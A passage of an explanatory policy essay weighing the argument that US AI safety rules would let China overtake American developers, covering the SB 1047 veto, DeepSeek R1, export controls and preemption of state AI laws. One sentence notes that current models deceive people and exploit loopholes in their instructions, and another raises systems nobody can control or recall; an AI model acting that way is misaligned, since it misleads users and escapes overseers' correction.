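He objected mainly that the bill covered only large and expensive models. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation. None of the reasons that news outlets quoted from his message concerned China.

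Newsom came closest to mentioning China in the opening lines of the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), where he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But a governor could worry about losing those companies to Texas as easily as to China. He may have privately given some weight to the argument that regulation would let China catch up, but there is little evidence that it decided the bill's fate. Two of his objections point towards wider regulation, covering small models and dangerous uses, which would be odd if China were his main concern.

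Newsom announced at the same time that leading researchers would advise the state on AI safeguards. Wiener was not reassured. In a post quoted in *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*, he wrote that the companies building this technology now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

### The argument in four steps

The website's warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead" compresses a longer argument, which needs four premises:

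1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
2. The rule would slow American developers down.
3. The delay would cost the United States its lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule would prevent.

The first can be measured, and the measurements changed quickly in 2024. China's longest lag, the one behind GPT-4, ended only in May, and scores converged over the following months. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The American lead there fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. Like other gaps given in points or percentages, these probably make China look closer than it was. The premise was weak when the legislature took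 up Wiener's bill, but much more plausible by the end of the year.

To support the second premise, opponents of SB 1047 needed to estimate how long the bill would delay developers. The estimate should have counted only the extra work, since a developer that already tests its models thoroughly loses little time when testing becomes compulsory. The bill would have been the first law of its kind in the country, so opponents had no similar US law to base an estimate on, and estimates for later state laws came only with the fight over preemption. Baidu waited six months for government approval under new and unfamiliar rules, which shows that official assessment can delay a model for a long time, but Wiener's bill left most of the testing to the developers themselves.

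The third premise depends on what kind of delay the rule causes. Suppose the American lead is seven months, Epoch AI's average, and testing adds a month to every release. If developers keep working on the next model while they test the current one, the lead falls to six months and stays there, because the next model is also one month late and not two. A rule that slowed development itself by 10% would be more serious. American developers would then lose 1.2 months every year, and the lead would last

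7 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 6 years.

Both calculations assume that Chinese developers keep advancing at the same speed. Insofar as they learn from American models, later American releases would slow them too. Nothing known about SB 1047 in 2024 suggested that it would delay American developers long enough to erase their entire lead. A supporter of the premise could still argue that even a smaller lead is a loss, but that is a more modest claim than the website's.

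The fourth premise compares two risks, and here it helps to write the comparison down. Let Δp be the amount by which the rule raises the chance of losing the lead, and L the harm that would follow. Let Δq be the amount by which it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and H the harm of that catastrophe. The China argument then needs

Δp × L > Δq × H.

Andreessen's claim that Chinese dominance is the greatest risk of AI is about how much harm losing the lead would do, not how much the rule would raise the chance of losing it. Even if that harm were ten times as large as the harm from a catastrophe, the rule would be worth having if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than ten times as much as it raised the chance of losing the lead. In 2024 the opponents had some evidence for the first of their four premises and were guessing at the other three. The supporters were also guessing how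 many disasters the tests would prevent.

### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, disputes the fourth premise by arguing that deregulation damages national security. He accepts national security as the goal, whereas critics of the China argument often say that safety matters more than winning. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that winning should come first and safety afterwards. He argues that this view makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies substantially, and the security gained from being first exceeds the dangers of haste.

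He argues that a lead in AI would not last because advances spread quickly. Researchers publish their methods and change employers, developers release their weights, and the cost of matching an earlier model keeps falling. He puts the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 at $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. If a rival can match any advance within months, a country that drops its safety rules gains a brief advantage but takes on a permanent risk.

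He then orders the dangers by when he expects them. Cheap fakes and automated hacking are already here. In May 2023, a doctored picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. Within a few years, he fears, AI models could help people without specialist training make biological weapons. This danger is the part of his argument most relevant to SB 1047. An American model that helps a terrorist group threatens American security however far behind China is, and without testing, the developer may not discover that the model can do this until it is public. Later, he expects competition to push governments and companies into deploying systems that nobody can control or recall.

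The paper's weakest part is its evidence that regulation does little to hold companies back. Most of it comes from other industries. British financial regulators let new companies try out products under supervision, and those that completed the trials attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the companies that succeeded may have been better ones, and the scheme is popular partly because it makes the ordinary rules easier to deal with. Abiri also cites a survey as early data from "AI-specific regulation", but the investors surveyed said that clear rules would help the market for digital assets, a category that includes cryptocurrencies. He uses Baidu's six-month delay to show that China regulates AI strictly, but elsewhere says that most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks, to show that regulation need not slow companies down. Both may be true of different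 models at different times, but Baidu's delay is evidence of the slowing effect that he is trying to play down.

He concedes that bad regulation can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. Someone could agree with all of that and still think SB 1047 was a bad bill, as Newsom did.

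### The case for staying ahead

The best reply to Abiri's claim about short leads is that American developers stayed ahead by continuing to make advances, though the lead from any one of them may last only a few months. A country can stay ahead for years this way. But if its margin is only a few months, it has less room for delay, so either side can use the speed of AI's spread as an argument.

How much a few months are worth depends largely on what one expects from AGI. Abiri allows that sacrificing safety rules "might prove rational" if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Some people expect such benefits because they think advanced systems will speed up the development of their successors, so a small lead will grow, while safety discoveries will spread to everyone, including those who did not slow down to make them. They also argue that democracies should reach AGI first, before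 an authoritarian government can use it to entrench its own values. A third argument is that researchers can learn to make advanced systems safe only by working with them, and that strict rules would prevent that work.

Abiri answers the last point fairly well. Researchers already have full access to current models and still struggle to stop them from deceiving people or exploiting loopholes in their instructions, so access alone is not enough. Mandatory testing would also give researchers more chances to study such failures. He points to the rules that biologists drew up for recombinant DNA research in 1975, after a voluntary pause. Those rules let the work continue for decades without a reported accident.

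He responds to the idea that democracies should build AGI first by arguing that they could not keep it to themselves, because rivals would steal or copy it. One of his examples is wrong. He says that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the article he cites is about the leak of an earlier Meta model in March 2023, and Meta published Llama 3's weights itself. The danger of theft is still real, and it undermines a strategy of racing ahead, but it most clearly supports tighter security at AI companies, which many advocates of racing also want.

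His reply about compounding leads is less convincing. He says that early regulation of nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied. But his main example, the Chemical Weapons Convention, also binds rivals, so it shows that countries can gain from restraint they agree on together. A Californian law would have placed no such obligation on developers in China. The argument about biological weapons is a better defence of a rule that binds only one side, because such a rule would protect Americans whether or not China did the same.

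## DeepSeek R1, January 2025

Chinese models gained on American ones throughout 2024, but few people outside the industry noticed until January 2025. On January 20, DeepSeek, a company that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1. Within ten days, people were citing it as a reason for fewer rules on American developers, a reason for tighter chip controls, and proof that the controls had failed.

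### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced such models in September 2024 with a preview of o1. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December, and published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them.

Much of the extra training was trial and error. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers describe giving V3 problems whose answers a program could check, mainly in mathematics and coding. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward r, mostly for being right. The researchers then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

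A = (r − average r) ÷ standard deviation of r.

If four of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the others score 0, each right attempt has an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

This method doesn't require people to write out worked solutions for the model to imitate. R1-Zero, a trial version trained only this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. But it mixed Chinese and English in the same answer, so for R1 the researchers added examples of readable reasoning and more rounds of training.

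DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. It took o1's scores from official reports because OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China.

| Test | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Competitive programming (share of human competitors beaten) | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
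| Editing code in several languages (Aider-Polyglot) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and competitive programming but clearly worse at recalling facts. Four days after its release, it tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking.

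David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at three to six months in an interview quoted in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. That estimate was fair for R1, which came out four months after the preview of o1, but by December the lag had grown to about eight months.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay written about a week after R1's release, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that training models to reason was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore match one another for a while, until the leaders began spending hundreds of millions.

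### Where $5.6 million comes from

The number that made DeepSeek famous is the cost of training V3, not R1. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's researchers say they used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. They count 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the finishing stages, which makes 2.788 million in all. They then assume that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

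2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

Running all 2,048 chips at once, that is about 57 days of work.

The chip-hours are plausible. Based on V3's size and the amount of text it was trained on, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training should take about 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 2.5 million chip-hours. The number is this low partly because V3 has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (its weights) for each piece of text it processes. Outsiders can check the model's size because the weights are public, but as Amodei points out, they have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of text.

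A correct figure for one training run can still be a bad figure for what it costs to compete with OpenAI. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that theirs excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out:

- **R1's own training.** A later version of the R1 paper puts this at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. The researchers had first tried the method on a smaller model, using older A100 chips.
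- **Buying the chips.** Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which he values at about $1 billion. At that average price, the 2,048 chips for V3 alone would have cost around $41 million.
- **Salaries, and the cost of running the model for users.**
- **Other companies' work.** Some of the web pages V3 learned from contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose.

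Journalists often compared the $5.6 million with an American company's total spending. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, noted that the figure excluded research, but he attributed both the figure and a December release date to R1 instead of V3.

The saving is smaller but still large when one training run is compared with another. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B on the more powerful H100, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took, for a model no better than V3. Amodei says his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was still better than V3 at real programming.

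He also argues that V3 was no cheaper than people should have expected. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year, and that V3's real saving was about half what it appeared to be, because it was weaker than the American models. A model eight times cheaper than American ones from a year before would then be on trend. The argument depends heavily on the guessed rate, since his own team's published estimate, from 2020, was a factor of 1.68 a year, which would make an eightfold saving remarkable. He has reasons to think the true rate is now higher, including better hardware, but he also runs a company whose investors were worried that week.

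### The fall in the markets

On Monday 27 January, American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. DeepSeek had published V3 and its cost a month earlier without a similar reaction. Since then, its app had become the most downloaded on Apple's App Store. Amodei suspects that R1 caught people's attention partly because it showed users its chain of reasoning, which o1 kept hidden.

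Robert Trager of Oxford University, one of the experts Meyer interviewed, thought investors were betting that a "fast follower" could capture much of the profit from AI without paying to be at the frontier. If they were right, American companies would have less reason to buy so many chips. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling". In his experience companies spend their savings on training better models, so cheaper training does not lower the demand for chips.

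Donald Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call for our industries", but according to the Internet Governance Project (2025), he said no when a reporter asked whether it was a threat to national security. He expected AI to become much cheaper and called that "a very good development". On the day Nvidia's shares fell, he also threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan. Nvidia has its chips made there, so the tariffs would have raised the cost of American data centres. A week earlier, he had announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on such centres.

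### Sacks and the repeal of Biden's order

Sacks used R1 to defend Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies.

R1 could not have caused the repeal, because Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released the model. The Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* notes that the revocation kept a campaign promise. Sacks claimed only that events had proved the decision right, which requires that the order slowed American developers.

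Biden had signed the executive order on AI in October 2023. Much of it directed government agencies to study the effects of AI on areas such as cybersecurity, education and jobs, according to RFID Journal's *DeepSeek Emergence Comes as Trump Focuses on AI*. Its main requirement for companies was to report their most powerful models and safety test results to the government. The reporting threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same as in California's SB 1047, and still no public model was known to have crossed it. OpenAI released o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match with R1, while the order was in force. It is hard to find evidence that the order set American companies back by months, as claimed.

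Sacks's case would be stronger as an argument about what the order might have become. Models were growing quickly, so a rule that affected almost nobody in 2024 might have affected every leading developer by 2026, and officials could have added to it. However, R1 is not evidence for that argument.

Sacks also implied that China had no similar rules, which was wrong, as Meyer pointed out the day after the market fell.

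R1 did expose a weakness in rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power. Training V3 took about 3% of the computing power that would have triggered the reporting duty in Biden's order, and R1's extra training added little. If DeepSeek had been a Californian company, neither the order nor SB 1047 would have required it to test R1. Gavin Newsom had objected to the bill on these grounds. DeepSeek's own tests suggest that R1 warranted some scrutiny. Without the filter DeepSeek uses on its own service, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of a set of sensitive questions, compared with 9.0% for o1. The filter reduced R1's figure to 8.5%, but people who download the model don't have to use one.

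Some observers expected R1 to push Trump away from deregulation. *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda* (2025), published by the law firm Mintz on 30 January, suggested that R1 called his hands-off approach into question. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that week to cut off American collaboration with China on AI (MRC Free Speech America, 2025).

### Amodei and the case for tighter controls

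Amodei wrote that R1 made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He argued that if better methods let both countries get more out of each chip, the country with more chips gains more. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought American companies would have those chips but China could neither make nor smuggle that many, so the controls would determine whether China also had this kind of AI.

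On this view DeepSeek's success did not count against the controls, because nobody had designed them to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. Amodei went through the mix of chips that SemiAnalysis reported DeepSeek to have:

| Chip | Position under US rules | How DeepSeek probably got it |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Under controls for China since its release | Smuggling, if it had any |
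| H800 | Legal until October 2023 | Bought before the ban |
| H20 | Still legal in January 2025 | Bought legally |

Amodei was careful to say that these reports might be wrong, and Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant".

The H800 matters most, because DeepSeek says it trained both V3 and R1 on it. Nvidia made this chip for China to fit through the gap in the 2022 thresholds, which BIS closed in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 at the end of 2024, more than a year after the ban, on chips that it could probably have bought quite legally. (Meyer's article says the chips DeepSeek claimed to use faced no controls, which by then was out of date.)

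V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule had a loophole. It is much weaker evidence about the 2023 rule, because chips last for years and a ban on new sales does not remove those already in data centres. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%, and that they might need another year or two to have a strong effect.

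Amodei writes in his essay that the controls were "actually working and adapting", but also that DeepSeek's resources were not much smaller than those of American companies. If DeepSeek had enough chips, the controls had not yet worked on it. He can hold both views only if he expects most of the controls' benefit to come later.

Later events partly support him. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took only about twice as much computing power to train as V3 had a year earlier, which fits his prediction that Chinese developers would struggle to scale up. But despite the shortage of chips, the best Chinese models of 2026 were still only four to eight months behind on most measures.

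### Useless or counterproductive

A third group thought R1 discredited the controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* makes a mild version of this claim, that even effective hardware controls cannot completely stop a country from improving its models. That is surely right, but a policy that slows a rival without stopping it may still be worth having. DeepSeek's own chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

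Two days after the market fall, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity was forcing Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently. It also said that American companies were losing sales under the controls.

One can work out how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose that what a country can do with AI depends on its computing power multiplied by how efficiently it uses it. If controls remove a share c of the computing power, they backfire only if they also cause efficiency to rise by more than

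1 ÷ (1 − c) − 1.

If the controls cut China's computing power by 10% to 15%, as Bresnick estimates, efficiency has to rise by only 11% to 18% to make up for the loss. DeepSeek may well have managed that, so the claim is quite plausible for early 2025. If the controls eventually halved China's computing power, they would have to make efficiency double, on top of any improvement that would have happened anyway. The claim gets harder to defend the longer the controls last, provided they remain effective.

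American companies can also copy DeepSeek's methods because it published its designs, and a developer with more chips gains more from them. Amodei denies that export controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's ingenuity.

Later research gives some support to the idea that scarcity changed what Chinese engineers worked on. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards running and adapting models with less computing power. It also measured how often developers copied public language-model projects to build on them. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

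The study shows that these changes happened together, but not that one caused the other. ChatGPT appeared a month after the first controls and gave Chinese developers a strong separate reason to take up language models. China's government had also been promoting open-source software for years. The study measures effort and interest, so it does not show whether Chinese models ended up better than they would have been with unlimited chips.

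### What entered policy

R1 changed the tone in Washington more than the agenda. The week it came out, Trump had already ordered an AI action plan within 180 days and called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". Stargate and the Diffusion Rule also came before the market fell. Trager expected Trump to keep the rule because it gave the United States leverage over countries that wanted more chips, but the administration dropped it in May.

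In March OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the plan. The document mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, by Transformer's count. OpenAI gave beating China as its reason for building data centres faster, getting the government to use more AI and letting developers train on copyrighted material. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, quote its warning that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two articles are not independent.

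Some of these requests have a stronger link to China than others. Data centres add computing power, which is America's clearest advantage. Copyright could matter too, if Chinese developers trained freely on material that American ones had to pay for. Selling more AI to government departments would raise OpenAI's revenue, but it would do little by itself to keep American models ahead.

Submissions like this often contain little evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on American AI policy and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in documents of the same length. The study measured evidence by counting citations, so a company that drew on its own unpublished experience would score badly.

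The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and more use of AI by the government, especially the Pentagon. All of these appear in OpenAI's submission or fit with it. This overlap is weak evidence that OpenAI changed anyone's mind, because Trump had favoured deregulation and new data centres before the submission, and the plan did not adopt OpenAI's request on copyright.

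The plan's export proposals drew on both camps. It called for spreading American chips and models among allies, as Sacks wanted. It also called for stricter enforcement of the existing chip controls, including ways to check where a chip is, and for closing loopholes in the controls on parts for chipmaking machines. Amodei had asked for loopholes to be closed and for the H20 to be banned, but the plan did not propose an H20 ban.

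The plan's policies on models show R1's influence most clearly. The plan encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, at a time when DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had the best ones. It also raised concerns about political censorship in Chinese models and directed CAISI to evaluate them. None of this had been a priority for Trump's team in the first days of his term.

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant, reacting to the plan's opening line, said it was very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails when America was declaring a race for dominance.

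## The attempt to block state AI laws, 2025–2026

After Trump revoked Biden's order, the federal government required very little of AI developers, and state legislatures became the main source of new rules. The White House and its allies in Congress then spent two years trying to block these state rules. One of their most frequent arguments was that a patchwork of state laws would let China catch up.

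### The hearing of May 2025

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on AI on 8 May 2025. He said beforehand, in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

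At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz asked the four witnesses who was winning. All said America was ahead, though Altman put the lead at "not a huge amount of time" and Smith called the race close. Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to make developers get government approval in advance, as he said the EU does. Altman said it would be "disastrous", and Su and Smith agreed. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, replied that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing that. Altman told him that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good".

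The witnesses had bigger worries than state laws. Senator Tim Sheehy asked each of them to name, in five words or less, what they needed from the government to win. Smith wanted electricians and AI education, Intrator wanted large projects to be easier to build, Su wanted policies to help companies innovate faster, and Altman wanted a supply chain and "sensible policy".

Cruz's model was the light regulation of the early internet, including what he called a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes, passed in 1998. That moratorium originally lasted three years, and it restricted taxes rather than safety rules. He also said California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it.

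At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. Smith thought it would let the federal government lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". He was supporting a transfer of regulation from the states to Washington, but the moratorium Republicans proposed that month would have suspended state rules without creating federal ones.

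### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium into the year's main budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI. In the Senate, Cruz tied it to federal broadband money, which would have given states a financial reason to comply.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, gives examples from the campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws. The head of an industry association called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements said that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Transformer reports that the American Edge Project ran its own advertisements that year on Facebook and television, warning of an AI race and urging Americans to "protect America's competitive edge".

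On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and led the effort to strike the whole provision. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a longtime advocate of confronting China, also campaigned against it.

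These conservatives mostly argued that states should be free to protect their residents, especially children, while Congress had nothing to replace state laws. Few of them disputed that China was close to the United States in AI, but they didn't think this justified blocking state laws. The vote margin exaggerates how many senators felt strongly, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed.

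### What the states passed

In September 2025 Gavin Newsom signed Scott Wiener's SB 53, a narrower bill than Wiener's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. In December New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes what the California and New York bills require. The largest developers must publish a safety policy and check whether their models could help someone hack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons. They must also tell the government about serious dangers, and may not punish employees who report violations. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

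Neither law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model, the kind of rule Cruz had asked his witnesses about.

### The order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill in the autumn of 2025 and failed again. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which instructs the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws would lose access to part of their federal broadband money. Cruz's version of the moratorium had included similar financial pressure.

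The order refers to a race with "adversaries" but never names China. Trump named China in a statement quoted in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), saying that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". The order also gives reasons unrelated to China, including the burden on start-ups and the claim that some states force ideological bias into models. It singles out only Colorado's law, which concerned discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring, not the safety of frontier models.

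David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI, had already used the China argument against Biden's order. He was now to advise on which state laws to challenge and to help draft a federal law that would preempt them. The draft could not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or how states themselves buy and use AI.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has said at each stage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Butler's group replied that the commission cannot cancel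 state laws either.

The administration still got some of what it wanted by pressuring states. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a bill much like SB 53. It required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days, and it protected whistleblowers. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", and the bill died there, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

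Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the state had already postponed it.

### From a freeze to a floor

In August 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million ahead of the midterm elections. According to Transformer, it set out to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

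In 2026 Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, took the argument further, claiming that Chinese propaganda was trying to turn Americans against data centres and that lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into it". Even if he is right about the propaganda, a rule can still be sound if a rival government would like it.

The preemption bills in Congress began to include regulation. The White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national law in March 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze, including Fiefia, who later called three years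 "a lifetime in AI."

Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would bar states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and would create federal duties in all three areas instead. SB 53 requires risk disclosure and incident reporting, but not outside audits. The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). SB 53 gives Californian officials no such power, so a company that wanted preemption to escape regulation would have been worse off under this bill.

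On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trahan then proposed turning the preemption clause into a floor, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

She would still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of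 a veto as an opening for a light federal law.

At the start of December, no federal statute overrode state AI laws in general. Butler, Fiefia and the industry lobbyist Matt Schruers debated federal preemption at a conference that week. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia and Butler doubted a comprehensive law would pass within a year, and that Schruers expected only some movement.

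### How much time the laws cost

Trump's claim that China would "easily" catch up implies that state laws take away much of American developers' lead. Alexander tried to estimate the cost of the safety laws. He supports such laws, but he states his assumptions so that others can change them.

He started with two non-profit organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, and guessed their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a developer to do the same work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. At the lower figure, testing adds

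$25 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.1%.

People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested that it would total 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected safety advocates to demand next.

The 0.1% figure depends heavily on the size of the training run. For a model that cost $1 billion, the same $25 million would be 2.5%. The 1% figure is an informal guess by insiders, though they have little reason to understate the cost of a law they have to comply with.

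A percentage of cost can be turned into time. Suppose that a developer loses a share c of the computing power it would have used for training, and that the computing power in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, roughly the pace of recent years. The developer reaches any given level late by

t = ln(1 ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ ln 5 years.

With slower growth, the same loss takes longer to make up:

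| Share of computing power lost | Delay with fivefold growth a year | Delay with threefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 3 days |
| 2% | 5 days | 7 days |
| 10% | 24 days | 35 days |

The delay does not build up from year to year as long as the share stays the same.

Two days is too little for anyone to measure against a lead of four to eight months. If Alexander's estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the laws would shorten the lead by a little over three weeks, or between a tenth and a fifth. That would be a real loss, but China would still be months behind.

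The laws might also protect the US lead a little. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes developers disclose how they secure the weights of unreleased models. Good security stops Chinese spies as well as other thieves, and a stolen model could shorten the lead by far more than a few days.

### Waiting periods and conflicting laws

Other kinds of regulation would burden developers much more. If a law made developers wait 90 days before releasing each finished model, the public would get every model 90 days later, however rich the company was. By the same formula, a 90-day delay is equivalent to losing about a third of a developer's computing power. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers could train the next model while they waited, but it still helps explain why Altman and Smith feared approval rules more than testing.

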